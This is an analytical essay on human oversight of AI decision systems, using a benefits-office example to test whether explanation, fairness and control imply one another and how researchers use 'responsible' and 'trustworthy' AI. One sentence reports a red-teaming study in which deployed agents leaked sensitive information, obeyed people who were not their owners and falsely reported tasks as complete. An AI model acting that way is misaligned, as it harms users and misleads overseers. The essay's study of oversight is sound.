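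An overseer with fitting intentions wants to mitigate risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. Conflicting roles can prevent this. In an example from Sterz and colleagues, an HR manager must invite only the best candidates to interview and must also correct unfairness in the software that ranks them. If she can correct it only by inviting candidates who look less suitable, she cannot do both. The caseworker has a similar conflict if her performance review depends on how much money she saves.

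Sterz and colleagues regard causal power, epistemic access and self-control as jointly sufficient for moral responsibility. On their account, an effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person with fitting intentions, which connects oversight with the theory of control. But a person can be responsible without being effective. For example, a racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overrides high rankings of people of colour is fully responsible for what he does, but his oversight makes things worse.

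Each condition can be met to a different degree, and the paper does not specify how much is enough in a given setting. A caseworker might meet all four reasonably well and still prevent few harms if no reviewer could spot the remaining errors in a single file. The conditions are most useful for finding out why oversight is failing, but it is still necessary to count the harms.

### Oversight and control

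Writers who distinguish oversight from control draw the line in different places. Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum treat oversight as the wider notion in their framework for autonomous weapons, a grid of three periods (before, during and after deployment) and three layers (the technology, the people working with it and the institutions that govern both). Control by an operator during use covers only a small part of the grid. Even if nobody can steer an autonomous weapon after its release, commanders can set rules beforehand and investigators can ask questions afterwards.

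Those questions matter because accountability here means an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to a forum that can question it and pass judgement. An operator cannot provide accountability alone, however good her controls are. On this view, comprehensive human oversight combines control mechanisms at all three layers.

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control from oversight. Control consists of technical and operational measures, taken before or during use, that prevent failures. Oversight takes place after use or belongs to governance, and it detects failures, repairs them or gives people a reason to avoid future ones. Manheim and Homewood draw on research about company boards by Cullen and Brennan, who found the same confusion of terms there and distinguished the capacity to start, limit or stop an action from the job of watching what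 others do.

Oversight can prevent harm only when combined with control. Testers may discover before launch that the benefits model flags everyone with a foreign bank account, but the discovery protects nobody unless someone can change the model or stop the launch.

On these definitions, a caseworker who approves each flag exercises control, while a panel that reviews last quarter's flags exercises oversight. Gaube and colleagues would call both oversight. Insisting on the difference has a practical purpose. In the comments on *No, we're not getting meaningful oversight of AI*, a blog post about the paper, the post's author hopes that better standards will make it harder for companies to claim oversight that is not happening or may not be possible. Manheim and Homewood want organisations to document which risk each method addresses, when it operates, what people do, what conditions it depends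 on, how it could fail and when somebody will review it. Reporting only that there is a human in the loop would not meet this standard.

Such a record should also show when a method stops working. A safety plan for a self-driving car may rely on an adult passenger to take over, which fails if a family sends its children to school alone in the car. Some systems, such as a car's fuel injection, operate too fast for anyone to supervise in real time. When a language model changes the code of a complex program, a reviewer may have enough time but still not understand what the change will do. Review after the event works well for a bank that can reverse a fraudulent payment. It works less well in the benefits office, where a family that wins an appeal can recover its arrears but not the flat it lost in the meantime.

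The definitions do not reliably distinguish people who oversee a system from people who control it. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line with a human quality inspector. The inspector oversees the 'system' from outside if the term covers only the machines, but she is a control within it if the term also covers her. They leave this choice to management, provided that the organisation states clearly how it supervises the line. They also recognise a form of "active oversight" in which people monitor a system in real time and intervene, which is hard to distinguish from real-time control. Whichever word an organisation prefers, it is still useful to ask whether a measure can stop a harm or only discover it.

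### Oversight before an agent acts

To show why AI agents need anticipatory oversight, Baum and colleagues imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of items of her correspondence an hour. During one week it declines several meetings, each for a sensible reason. Only by looking at the whole week's record could she see that it has mostly turned away students asking for supervision, because students tend to write at short notice. She would gain little from having an agent if she had to approve every step, but if she waits until the pattern is visible, the students have already gone without supervision.

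Under anticipatory oversight, a human supervisor would set the conditions for the agent's work beforehand and examine the results afterwards. The approach combines several traditions, including human factors research, in which Thomas Sheridan divided a supervisor's job into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. Monitoring is the hardest of these tasks for people to sustain, and it becomes less practical as automation increases, so the supervisor has to do more of the work before and after the agent acts.

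In Peter Drucker's similar model of management, a manager sets goals and limits, lets a subordinate do the work and then assesses the results. But the subordinate has absorbed the norms of a profession, and the manager can ask whether they understand why something matters. A person who delegates to an AI agent (the principal) cannot count on this, so she has to make her distal reasons explicit in a form the agent can track.

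Baum and colleagues call the result a normative agenda. It specifies the agent's purpose, what it may and may not do, which values it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back. Developers can train an agent to follow its agenda, and technical restrictions can block some departures from it. The principal then reads the record and revises the agenda. After the week of declined meetings, she might realize that she cares more about supervision than the agenda reflects, and she could add a rule that the agent consult her before turning a student away. Humans still intervene, in cases the agenda specifies in advance.

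A person who oversees an agent like this will not foresee most of what it does. Baum and colleagues argue that she must still answer for it, under a principle they call strict moral answerability. Suppose her agenda was adequate, but a confidential manuscript leaks through an interaction nobody could have predicted. She owes her collaborator an explanation, even though she may not deserve blame. David Shoemaker's theory of responsibility implies otherwise. It requires that a person had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and she had none when the leak happened. Maximilian Kiener, a co-author of the paper, replies that she had an earlier opportunity, when she could take precautions against leaks in general. If the agent failed to follow a sound agenda, its provider may also have to answer, and neither party's responsibility reduces the other's.

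Kiener's reply makes a good case that somebody owes an explanation. Whether this closes the responsibility gap depends on what people thought was missing. The reply doesn't identify a person to blame for the leak, and the paper treats who should pay compensation as a separate question.

The paper also considers objections to anticipatory oversight as a whole. Agendas and inspection records might satisfy a regulator without changing what the agent does. Baum and colleagues cite *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* on how a human in the loop can lend legitimacy to decisions that nobody really controlled, and they accept that their safeguards only make this illusion of control easier to recognise. Luck also matters, because only one of two equally careful people may happen to write an agenda that covers the case that later arises. And the principal has to keep reading records and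 revising the agenda, so the loss of attention that made constant monitoring impractical could return at the inspection stage.

Two further limits matter more to a public body. The account covers one person supervising one or more agents, and Baum and colleagues say it needs further work before it applies to an institution or to several people who share the role. The council therefore cannot yet use it to work out how to oversee an agent that processes benefit claims. Current agents may also be unable to keep to an agenda. The paper cites an exercise in which Shapira and colleagues deliberately looked for failures in deployed agents. Some agents disclosed sensitive information, obeyed people who were not their owners, or reported a task as complete when it was not. Baum and colleagues conclude that organisations should postpone using any high-risk agent that needs anticipatory oversight but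 cannot yet support it.

### Five aims

All these accounts make preventing harm central, but people also want humans involved for other reasons. Debates on human control raise at least five aims: safety and precision, responsibility and accountability, morality and dignity, democratic engagement and consent, and institutional stability. These aims differ in what would count as success and who would have to act.

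If the aim of oversight is safety and precision, it succeeds when it leads to fewer and less serious errors than any alternative arrangement would. Only measurement can show where a person helps. She might help most by approving each decision, watching for exceptions or deciding where to deploy the system. Sometimes she will not help, as when a ship's defences must respond to a swarm of drones faster than the crew can. Sterz and colleagues note the irony that organisations often introduce AI to overcome the imperfections of human experts and then appoint the same experts to oversee it. If the benefits model made fewer mistakes alone, the office would have no reason under this aim to keep the caseworker.

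Responsibility and accountability, as aims of human oversight, depend on different people. Responsibility is achieved when an identifiable person can properly answer for a harm. A law can achieve this for legal purposes by naming the system's owner in advance, even if the owner had no part in the decision. Moral responsibility also requires the knowledge, power and self-control described above. Accountability is achieved when others can find out why a decision went one way rather than another, and can judge the reasons. Software might supply some of those reasons, but an ombudsman, a court or some other forum has to ask for them.

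Some people argue on grounds of morality and dignity that certain decisions should not be left to machines, however accurate. The usual example is killing, but similar arguments apply to end-of-life care and perhaps to stopping a family's income. Oversight then succeeds only if a human really makes the decision, so a caseworker must judge every claim herself. Auditing a sample each month would contribute nothing to this aim, even if it greatly reduced errors.

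Democratic engagement and consent depend on people outside the office using the system. This aim is met if the people subject to the system understand it well enough to accept, refuse or contest its use, and if the public has some say in whether to use it. A prisoner may want to challenge the risk score in his parole hearing even if the tool is accurate and its errors fall evenly on different racial groups, because he may know something about his own case that the tool left out. The office can help by offering information and an appeal that can change the result, but a caseworker cannot consent on a claimant's behalf.

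The stability of institutions is a more awkward aim, because the appearance of control may be enough to serve it. A backup driver who makes an automated vehicle no safer might still reassure pedestrians and maintain trust in the service just by being visible. Using a driver this way seems defensible if the vehicle is already safe and the company is honest about what the driver does. If the company isn't honest, it is creating the illusion of control that Gaube and colleagues warn about, and the driver may become the scapegoat after an accident.

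### Where the aims conflict

Sterz and colleagues choose risk mitigation as the main objective of human oversight and, at first sight, see no inherent conflict between their account and other objectives such as accountability or human autonomy. These objectives often don't conflict in practice. For example, a caseworker with more time for each claim will probably catch more errors, give better reasons and listen to more claimants.

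Some conflicts arise from how an office designs the job. Suppose the caseworker must file a report whenever she dismisses a flag, so that auditors can read her reasons. Sterz and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that overseers who doubt they could explain an override well may leave the output alone. A caseworker who strongly suspects that a flag is wrong, but cannot say exactly why, might therefore confirm it, and an honest family would lose money because of a rule meant to make the office more accountable. If this happens, the office could also require a report for confirmations, so that agreeing with the model is no longer easier, though the caseworker would get through fewer claims.

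Sterz and colleagues describe using conformal prediction to divide decisions between people and machines. The system produces a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set contains only one answer, the system acts on it without consulting anyone. If it contains several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, restricting people's choices in this way has made the joint decisions more accurate.

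The benefits office could use the method to sort claims into three groups: pay, ask for documents, or stop the payment and investigate. If the office sets the probability at 95% and the method works as well as it has elsewhere, the office will make fewer mistakes, which serves the aim of precision. If fewer honest families lose money, it serves safety too. But when the set contains only "stop and investigate", a family's income stops without a human deciding that it should. For someone who objects to this on grounds of dignity, the arrangement has failed even though it is more accurate.

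The caseworker also loses some causal power. The set may leave out the right answer in up to one claim in twenty, on average. If it contains only "ask for documents" and "stop and investigate", she can't pay the family immediately, even if she knows she should. The office could let her decide every claim freely again, but if accuracy had improved because of the restrictions, some of the old mistakes would return. The council would then have to decide how many more mistakes to accept so that a person makes each decision.

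## Whether explanation, fairness or control implies the others

Many people expect explanation, fairness and human control to occur together. According to *Beyond XAI* (2023), a survey of AI principles found that 26 of the 28 that address explainability also mention fairness. The title of *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) goes further by equating explainability, a property of a model, with responsibility, an overall judgement on its use.

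One property implies another only if nothing could have the first without the second, so a single counterexample, even an invented one, refutes the implication. The weaker claim that one property usually helps bring about another can be true despite counterexamples, but it needs evidence from real systems.

### Kinds of explanation

Suppose the benefits office used a scorecard that gave a claim two points for a recent change of address and three for irregular income, and flagged claims that scored five. The caseworker could read the whole model and see that it would flag any seasonal worker who had just moved. A model that can be read in this way is explainable by design. If nobody can read a model directly, a separate method can produce a post-hoc explanation of it. That explanation could be wrong about the model, a risk the caseworker avoids by reading the scorecard itself. The scorecard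 also has to be simple, because a caseworker with a long queue would learn little from one of four hundred lines.

Explanations of either kind can be local, covering a single output, or global, covering how the model decides in general. In the workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had twenty minutes to check an AI system's grades on 82 student answers. They often checked every answer, and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about other approaches, such as using what they knew of the system's strengths and weaknesses to work out where it had awarded undeserved points. This approach requires global knowledge of the system, which a separate explanation for each grade might not provide.

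The caseworker and the claimant also need different explanations. She needs to know whether the flag is likely to be wrong, while he needs to know what he can contest or change. If the office tells him that his reported income varied by more than a third between months, he can send in his payslips. *Beyond XAI* cites work suggesting that people affected by a decision benefit from counterfactual explanations, which describe how a different input would have changed the output. Even a good letter to the claimant comes too late to help a caseworker who has already confirmed the flag, and the claimant won't see a chart on her screen unless she passes it on.

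### From explanation to oversight

The argument that explanation makes oversight possible has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An overseer can prevent a harm only if she can tell that an output is wrong.
2. She can tell this only if she understands why the system produced the output.
3. An explanation gives her that understanding.
4. Therefore she needs an explanation, and once she has one she can prevent the harm.

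Explainability does not by itself give a person control over a system. Sterz and colleagues expect it to improve an overseer's knowledge, but not her power to act, self-control or intentions. Gaube and colleagues add that a person with the authority and skill to intervene may still have no feasible way to do so, for instance because every option costs too much or comes too late.

The first half depends on the second premise, which is often false. If the model flags a claim for undeclared income and the bank statements show none, the caseworker knows the flag is wrong without knowing anything about the model.

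The premise is more plausible where no such check exists. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) uses an earlier version of the story about Herbert, the HR manager. Herbert has read the applications himself and puts a candidate called April in his top three because of her work experience, her grades at Yale, her foreign language and her time abroad. The accredited hiring system leaves her out. It may be biased against Black women, or it may have detected that people with exactly these qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so his choice to keep or drop April is arbitrary.

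Baum, Mantel and colleagues turn this into a dilemma. If Herbert agrees with the system, its recommendation adds nothing. If he disagrees and his own reasons are not conclusive, then without an explanation he cannot use the recommendation sensibly or properly be responsible for the result. He needs a reason explanation, which gives the considerations that the system relied on, including any that are false or irrelevant. If it cites April's college, hobbies and postcode, Herbert may recognise a historically Black college and a mainly Black neighbourhood, and become suspicious. They claim only that explanations make such knowledge easier to get. A manager who had never heard of proxies (innocent-looking facts that stand in for race or sex) might notice nothing wrong with the same list.

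The first half of the dilemma is too strong, because agreement from an independent and reliable source is a good reason to be more confident. Herbert could also settle some disagreements by comparing his past record with the system's. The paper concedes this, but replies that the two records may be equally good and that a record is hard to establish in hiring, because rejected candidates never get to show how they would have performed. This reply is persuasive for hiring but applies less to the benefits office, where the caseworker can often ask for another document. An overseer therefore depends most on explanation when she cannot find out the truth in time.

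### From explanation or review to fairness

Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, collected 175 articles that linked explanation and fairness and sorted their claims into seven types. Explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness, though some of the articles treated it as necessary and others as sufficient. An analyst can compare error rates between groups without any explanation of the model, and people can understand a model perfectly and still find it unfair, for example if a scorecard openly takes a point off for a foreign surname.

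More modest claims, that explanations help people find unfairness, trace its source or reduce it, are plausible within limits. An explanation may show that a model relies on nationality, and the vendor may then remove nationality from the data, but the model can still reach much the same result through surnames and addresses. Researchers call the vendor's mistake "fairness through unawareness". Deck and colleagues also cite a warning that dishonest companies could use misleading explanations to hide an unfair model. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a post-hoc method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs cannot reliably certify that the model is fair. The same survey argues that explanations can themselves be unfair, regardless of the predictions. For example, a method might describe the model accurately for citizens and badly for migrants,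 who would then find it harder to contest a flag.

*Non-Comparative Fairness for Human-Auditing and Its Relation to Traditional Fairness Notions* (2021) points out that no single fairness measure captures every source of discrimination and that some measures cannot be satisfied together. It concludes that people have to rely on human auditors. But human review leads to fair results only if the reviewer can recognise the unfairness that the measures miss and corrects it evenly.

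Human control may not ensure fairness when the overseer sees only one case at a time. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats inaccurate and unfair outputs as separate risks for an overseer to detect. A caseworker could correct a wrong flag without learning that it belonged to an unfair pattern.

A caseworker can also treat groups unequally. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) therefore measures disparity in the person's decisions rather than in the model's predictions. If *d* is a decision rule and *x* stands for the facts of a case, the disparity in that case is *d*(*x*, 1) − *d*(*x*, 0), the difference between the decision someone would get as a member of group 1 and as a member of group 0. The disparity of the rule is the average of this difference over all cases. An analyst can use this measure to compare the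 disparity in the same caseworker's decisions when she has no prediction, a prediction that ignores group membership, and one that uses it.

### From control to responsibility

The third argument is that control secures responsibility, because a person who controls a decision could have decided otherwise and knew what she was doing, and anyone who meets those conditions is responsible for the decision. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account this is true almost by definition, since tracing requires a person who understands the system and her own responsibility for it. The difficulty is that organisations tend to assume, without saying so, that a reviewer in the loop has control.

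Baum, Mantel and colleagues favor having a person in the loop partly because someone who may be blamed for a decision has an incentive to take care over it. They also appeal to justice, comparing April with Berta, the victim of a natural disaster. Unlike Berta, April was harmed by a system that people built and used, and she should be able to hold one of them to account. Even if she can identify the developers and buyers, they may not be suitable targets, because they did nothing wrong if they built or chose the least biased system possible. A human in the loop is at least easy to identify.

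The danger is that an office could easily stop at identifying such a person, whom Baum, Mantel and colleagues call only a candidate for responsibility, because she still needs to understand the recommendation. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns in a briefing on oversight that adding a human should not serve to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. Overseers seem to notice when they have no meaningful choice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants in that position saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

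Some kinds of responsibility require more control than others. In their paper on anticipatory oversight, Baum and colleagues start with answerability and turn to blame only if the answer fails. The 2022 paper accepts that an answer would do April some good, but argues that a victim of discrimination should also be able to resent and blame someone who deserves it. A manager who chose the system carefully could give April an answer but would not deserve her blame.

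### An invented example

In an invented example, a model screens claims from 500 honest people in group A and 500 in group B. It wrongly flags 10 people in group A (2%) and 30 in group B (6%). Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2023) note in *Equal Confusion Fairness* that most measures of group fairness compare statistics like these, which come from each group's confusion matrix, a table that counts each type of right and wrong output.

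The table shows how many wrong flags remain under four arrangements. The first three use this model, and the fourth uses a different one.

| Arrangement | Group A | Group B | Total | Risk in B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 10 | 30 | 40 | 3 to 1 |
| (a) Reviewer clears half the wrong flags in each group | 5 | 15 | 20 | 3 to 1 |
| (b) Reviewer clears 8 in A and 12 in B | 2 | 18 | 20 | 9 to 1 |
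| (c) Reviewer sees full explanations but may not overturn flags | 10 | 30 | 40 | 3 to 1 |
| (d) Opaque model with no reviewer | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 to 1 |

In (a), human oversight works, since it spares 20 families. The reviewer can also answer for the flags she confirmed, if she was in a position to spot the mistakes. The results are no fairer if fairness means equal risk, because an honest person in group B is still three times as likely to lose money, though the office could correctly reply that the gap has shrunk from four percentage points to two. The model need not be explainable, because the reviewer may have found the errors in bank statements.

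The oversight in (b) prevents exactly as many harms as the oversight in (a). But the reviewer clears four fifths of the wrong flags in group A and only two fifths of those in group B. She might believe she has favoured group B, because she cleared more people there. She can answer for each decision separately, but she won't see the pattern until somebody calculates the rate for each group.

The review in (b) looks even worse if fairness means that the same share of flags is wrong in each group, because the model's flags meet that standard before the review and not after it. Suppose the model also correctly flags 90 fraudulent claims in group A and 270 in group B. One flag in ten is then wrong in each group, and the vendor can truthfully say that its flags are equally reliable for both. If the reviewer leaves all the correct flags in place, about 2% of the remaining flags are wrong in group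 A and about 6% in group B.

Arrangement (c) satisfies only "explainable". The reviewer is an observer, so she does not provide effective oversight, and she cannot fairly be blamed for flags she had no power to remove. An analyst might still use her explanations to find out why group B is flagged so often, and the vendor could then change the model. Deck and colleagues distinguish learning about a model's fairness from altering it, and only altering it would spare a family from being flagged.

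Arrangement (d) has the fewest errors and spreads them evenly, so it is fair by the table's measure, but that measure covers only two groups. All four wrong flags could have fallen on single parents. To catch such cases, *A Framework for Fairer Machine Learning in Organizations* (2020) recommends that oversight include tests for unfairness to subgroups. The table also leaves out missed fraud, so a model that never flagged anyone would have a perfect score.

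The model in (d) is not explainable, and no reviewer answers for its four mistakes. It is not under meaningful human control on Albrecht and colleagues' strict reading, but it could be on the 2018 account if it met the tracking and tracing conditions. The error counts alone cannot show whether it does. Baum, Mantel and colleagues would allow an office to leave a responsibility gap open in a small number of cases, such as those with extreme time pressure or very low stakes, but stopping a family's income involves neither. Still, a council that chose (a) over (d) would leave 16 more honest families without money in order to have a reviewer who can answer for the decisions. Some councils might think that worth it, but they should tell the families so.

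None of the four arrangements is plainly "responsible" or "trustworthy". On the list that Kowald and colleagues use, (c) could count as transparent, and (d) as fair and probably accurate. The list does not determine which of the two is closer to deserving trust, although most claimants would surely prefer (d).

### Which links hold

Two of the links are necessary, and both are nearly true by definition. An overseer can prevent harm only if she can change something, and a person deserves blame for what she did only if she was in a position to know what she was doing. Meaningful human control in the 2018 sense therefore brings responsibility, though the mere presence of a reviewer does not. An explanation is one way to supply the knowledge that the second link requires. It becomes necessary in practice when the person has no other way to judge an output, as in Herbert's disagreement with the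 system.

In other cases, one property can help to achieve another without implying it. Explanation can help an overseer find errors and an analyst find the source of unfairness, and a reviewer can make results fairer by catching more of the errors that fall on the worse-treated group. Experiments are needed to show how often these benefits occur. Some supposed links do not exist. Results can be fair without an explanation, a reviewer or anyone who can answer for them, and an explanation alone gives nobody the power to act.

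Someone who thinks explanation, fairness and control belong together can accept all of this and reply that the four arrangements are badly designed. On this view, engineers build the three to work together, so it is unsurprising that one fails when another is missing. Liu and Xu take this view, arguing that people can intervene effectively only if they can understand how a system decides, and that fairness keeps the goals of their control in line with society's interests.

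Two papers make concrete proposals for such designs. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) proposes that the interface give a person the information she needs to decide whether and how to intervene, make clear how she and the system share control and responsibility, and let her undo an intervention. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) gives the example of Unica, who selects university applicants with the help of an AI system. While she considers an applicant, a second program analyses whether the system treats similar people alike and shows her the result. Such an analysis would also help the reviewer in (b). If it showed her that the model passes a nearly identical claim from group A, she would have evidence of unfairness in the file in front of her without waiting for the yearly statistics.

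This is the best reply, and it is right about design. An office that wants one of these properties will often do well to build the others too. But an auditor still cannot check one property and assume the rest, even in a well-designed office. Suppose the reviewer in (b) gets all this help and now clears 80% of the wrong flags in both groups. That leaves 2 in group A and 6 in group B, far fewer than before, but the risk in group B is still three times as high. To make the risks equal by review alone, she would have to clear 28 of the 30 wrong flags in group B and only 8 of the 10 in group A, which means finding the model's mistakes about group B more reliably than those about group A. It would probably be easier for the vendor to correct the model.

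Adding a reviewer to (d) might also halve its four errors, but they would be easy to miss among the same 360 correct flags as before.

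## Reviews of how researchers use "responsible" and "trustworthy"

If explanation, fairness and control can each occur without the others, anyone who calls a system "responsible" or "trustworthy" should say which of them the label includes, but researchers often don't. Several reviews of academic usage show that researchers have not settled on what the two labels mean, though some of the reviews' counts are weaker evidence than they appear.

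### Twelve reviews of responsible AI

Reyes-Cruz, Perez Vallejos and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling Responsible AI*, carried out an umbrella review (a review of existing reviews). They searched four databases for peer-reviewed systematic reviews on responsible AI, published in English between 2013 and May 2024. After removing duplicates, they had 555 papers. They rejected 406 based on their titles and abstracts, another 124 after reading parts of each, and 13 more after reading them in full, some because their methods weren't described well enough for others to repeat the work. The remaining 12 covered subjects as different as dentistry, auditing, the risks of ChatGPT and teaching children about AI through play.

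Five of the 12 papers never define or explain responsible AI, although all of them assume readers know what it involves. With so few papers, the proportion means little. Two of the 12 discuss responsible use without mentioning "responsible AI", and if those two are among the five, that would explain why they don't define it.

The reviews relate "responsible" to neighbouring terms in three ways. Some treat them as synonyms. One team widened its search to include "ethical", "trusted" and "trustworthy", and a team that searches this way cannot find out whether the terms differ. Other reviews treat responsibility as one principle alongside others such as equity, privacy and solidarity. Others use "responsible AI" as an umbrella term for a list of principles, such as transparency, fairness, privacy and avoiding harm. A council that promised "responsible AI" could therefore be promising one principle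 or the whole list.

Reyes-Cruz and colleagues also found five senses of "responsible" and "responsibility":

- Accountability, meaning that somebody answers for what a system does.
- An organisation's commitment to social responsibility, for instance a vendor's duty to weigh the benefits of its model against its effects on society.
- A set of practices or principles that guide how people develop and deploy AI.
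- Responsible use, which concerns the people who work with a system or live with its results, and what they need to learn about it.
- The motives and incentives, personal, professional or external, that lead people to follow the principles.

The caseworker in the benefits office could fit at least three of these senses. If responsibility means accountability, she may have to answer for a wrong flag. If it means following a set of practices, the office may be required to have someone in her role. If it means responsible use, she needs training. None of these senses specifies that she should catch wrong flags. One purpose the 12 reviews give for having a human in the loop is to share responsibility, and an office might think that putting her name on the file is enough to do that.

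None of the 12 reviews covered technical methods for making models fair or explainable. Perhaps the reviewers think of responsible AI as a matter of governance. The search may also have missed relevant work, because it required the words "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and many engineers write "machine learning" instead. The absence therefore doesn't show that engineers ignore responsibility.

### Five definitions in 254 papers

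Reyes-Cruz and colleagues cite an earlier count that looks even worse, but it is poor evidence that researchers use the term "responsible AI" without defining it. Göllner, Tropmann-Frick and Brumen (2024), in *Towards a Definition of a Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 254 papers and found only five that explicitly set out what makes AI responsible. However, their search terms did not include the word "responsible". They searched for papers from 2020 and 2021 that mentioned AI and privacy together with ethics, explanation or trust. Someone writing about protecting patients' data could use all of those terms and have no particular reason to define responsible AI.

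The five definitions are also more alike than the count suggests. All include fairness, accountability and transparency, and four include privacy. None includes human oversight, though the longest, which lists 12 items, includes human autonomy.

Göllner and colleagues then compared definitions of responsible, trustworthy, ethical and human-centred AI. Eight terms, which they put at 24% of the total, appeared under all four labels: explainability, safety, fairness, accountability, ethics, security, privacy and transparency. "Human control" also appeared, but not under all four.

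They used this overlap to write their own definition, under which responsible AI must be human-centred, secure users' trust through ethical decision-making, and explain automated decisions while protecting privacy. This definition treats trust as a result of responsibility, which makes "trustworthy" part of "responsible". The EU's guidelines could support the reverse order, because they list accountability as one of seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Comparing lists cannot settle which order is right. The eight shared terms may be common because they matter most, or because authors borrowed from the same few sources. A council that adopted this definition would also find nothing in it about who checks a flag or who may overturn it.

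### From a definition to a keyword

"Trustworthy AI" began with a clearer meaning, set out by the European Commission's 52-member expert group. In its first draft, in December 2018, the group called for an ethical purpose and technical robustness. After public comment, it made lawfulness a separate condition in the final version of April 2019. The group derived its seven requirements for trustworthy AI from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability.

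Other governments soon took up the term without the whole definition. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted recommendations that covered many of the same requirements but not all. The G20 then endorsed "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI" without defining "trustworthy". In 2021 the EU and the United States issued a joint statement on trustworthy AI that referred to the OECD's text instead of the EU's own guidelines. American policy documents had also begun to use the term after the EU's draft appeared, though the timing alone does not prove that the term came from the EU.

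The purpose could change along with the content. The 2025 survey *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* switches to "trustworthy AI" when it describes frameworks, and it gives the main aim as inducing trust so that more people rely on AI services. A vendor might induce trust with a reassuring screen even if the system doesn't deserve it.

*The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* (Probasco, Toney and Curlee, 2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines what a policy-maker would measure by counting papers that use the vocabulary of trustworthy AI to find out how much research there is on it. The team took its keywords from a risk framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dropped "valid" and "accurate", which are common throughout AI research, and added "trust", for a total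 of 13. Of 2,324,124 AI papers from 2010 to 2021, 322,209 (14%) had at least one of these keywords in the title or abstract.

They then read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers from 2021 for each keyword, 650 in all. Most of the keywords usually had the meaning that the framework gives them, but there were many exceptions. About a third of the papers on reliability used AI to make something else reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine. Roughly half of those on safety and half of those on security were also about applying AI to other problems. One paper matched the keyword "safety" because it was about software that detects whether people are wearing safety helmets, and another matched "resilience" because it was about the resilience of pigs.

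"Bias" was the most misleading keyword. Policy-makers usually use it to mean discrimination, but nearly two-thirds of the abstracts used it in a technical sense, for example for numerical values inside a model. In their summary, Probasco and colleagues describe researchers as evenly split between the two senses, which does not fit their more detailed account. These proportions show that the total of 322,209 is not a count of papers about trustworthy AI, but they cannot be used to correct it because the most cited papers are not a random sample.

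A keyword count can also miss relevant work. None of the 13 keywords refers to human oversight or human control, so a paper on how caseworkers catch a model's errors would count only if it used one of them. The nearest keyword, "accountability", was the rarest. Most of the highly cited papers that used it discussed the concept or its importance without proposing a way to achieve it.

### Studies of practitioners

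Published papers may poorly reflect how the people who build AI systems understand the labels. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025, about two-thirds of which used interviews. They found that practitioners had become more aware of responsible AI, work on it had become more professional and routine, and firms had adopted more toolkits and guidelines. But practitioners often lacked training and organisational support, and the available tools did not fit their particular products well.

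Deng and colleagues asked what practitioners do and what gets in their way, not what they think "responsible" requires. The reviewers themselves grouped studies of fairness, explainability, privacy, accessibility, safety and other topics under "responsible AI", so an engineer in one of these studies might have talked only about privacy and never used the term. The evidence comes mostly from a few countries, with participants from the United States in 130 of the 161 studies and participants from Asia in only nine. Only two studies included controlled experiments, so the review offers little evidence on whether teams that adopt responsible-AI practices build better systems.

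The review excluded studies that covered only public-sector developers or only end users, so the council would learn little from it about its own staff or about claimants. Researchers sometimes have good reasons to leave out the people a system affects. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), a study of responsible AI in a field concerned with exploitation, is based on interviews with professionals and none with survivors. But people who build a system and people who live with its decisions may well disagree about what would make it responsible.

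### Whether software can be responsible or trustworthy

Some critics think the labels would be mistaken even if everyone defined them. "Responsible" and "trustworthy" describe good people, and on most philosophical accounts they apply only to agents that can understand reasons and make commitments to others. The benefits model cannot understand that it owes anyone an explanation, so on this view it is neither responsible nor irresponsible.

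For trust, this is the old objection that trust is a relation between people. The philosopher Annette Baier supported it by observing that trust can be betrayed, whereas someone who merely relies on a thing can only be disappointed. A claimant may feel betrayed if a caseworker he trusted to read his letter threw it away unread. If the office's scanner jammed and destroyed the letter, he would be annoyed but could hardly say that the scanner had betrayed him.

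Some philosophers think we can trust things as well as people. C. Thi Nguyen argues that to trust something is to rely on it without questioning it, so a climber can trust her rope. The caseworker could trust the model in this sense, but she should not while she is supposed to be overseeing it, because relying on its flags without question is very close to automation bias. A claimant, however, might reasonably trust the office's decisions, partly because he knows that the caseworker does not simply trust the model.

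A more practical objection is that the labels can hide the people at fault. Suppose a family wrongly loses its income and the office explains that its "responsible AI" made a mistake. The family may blame the software, while the vendor who skipped a test and the manager who cut the time for reviews get less attention. This is not a responsibility gap, because these people can fairly be held responsible.

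The labels might also give vendors the wrong incentive. A vendor that wants people to trust its model can improve the model or give it a name and a friendly voice, since people often trust a machine more when it seems human. The name and voice may well be cheaper, but they could do harm in the benefits office, because a caseworker who has come to like the assistant may check its flags less carefully.

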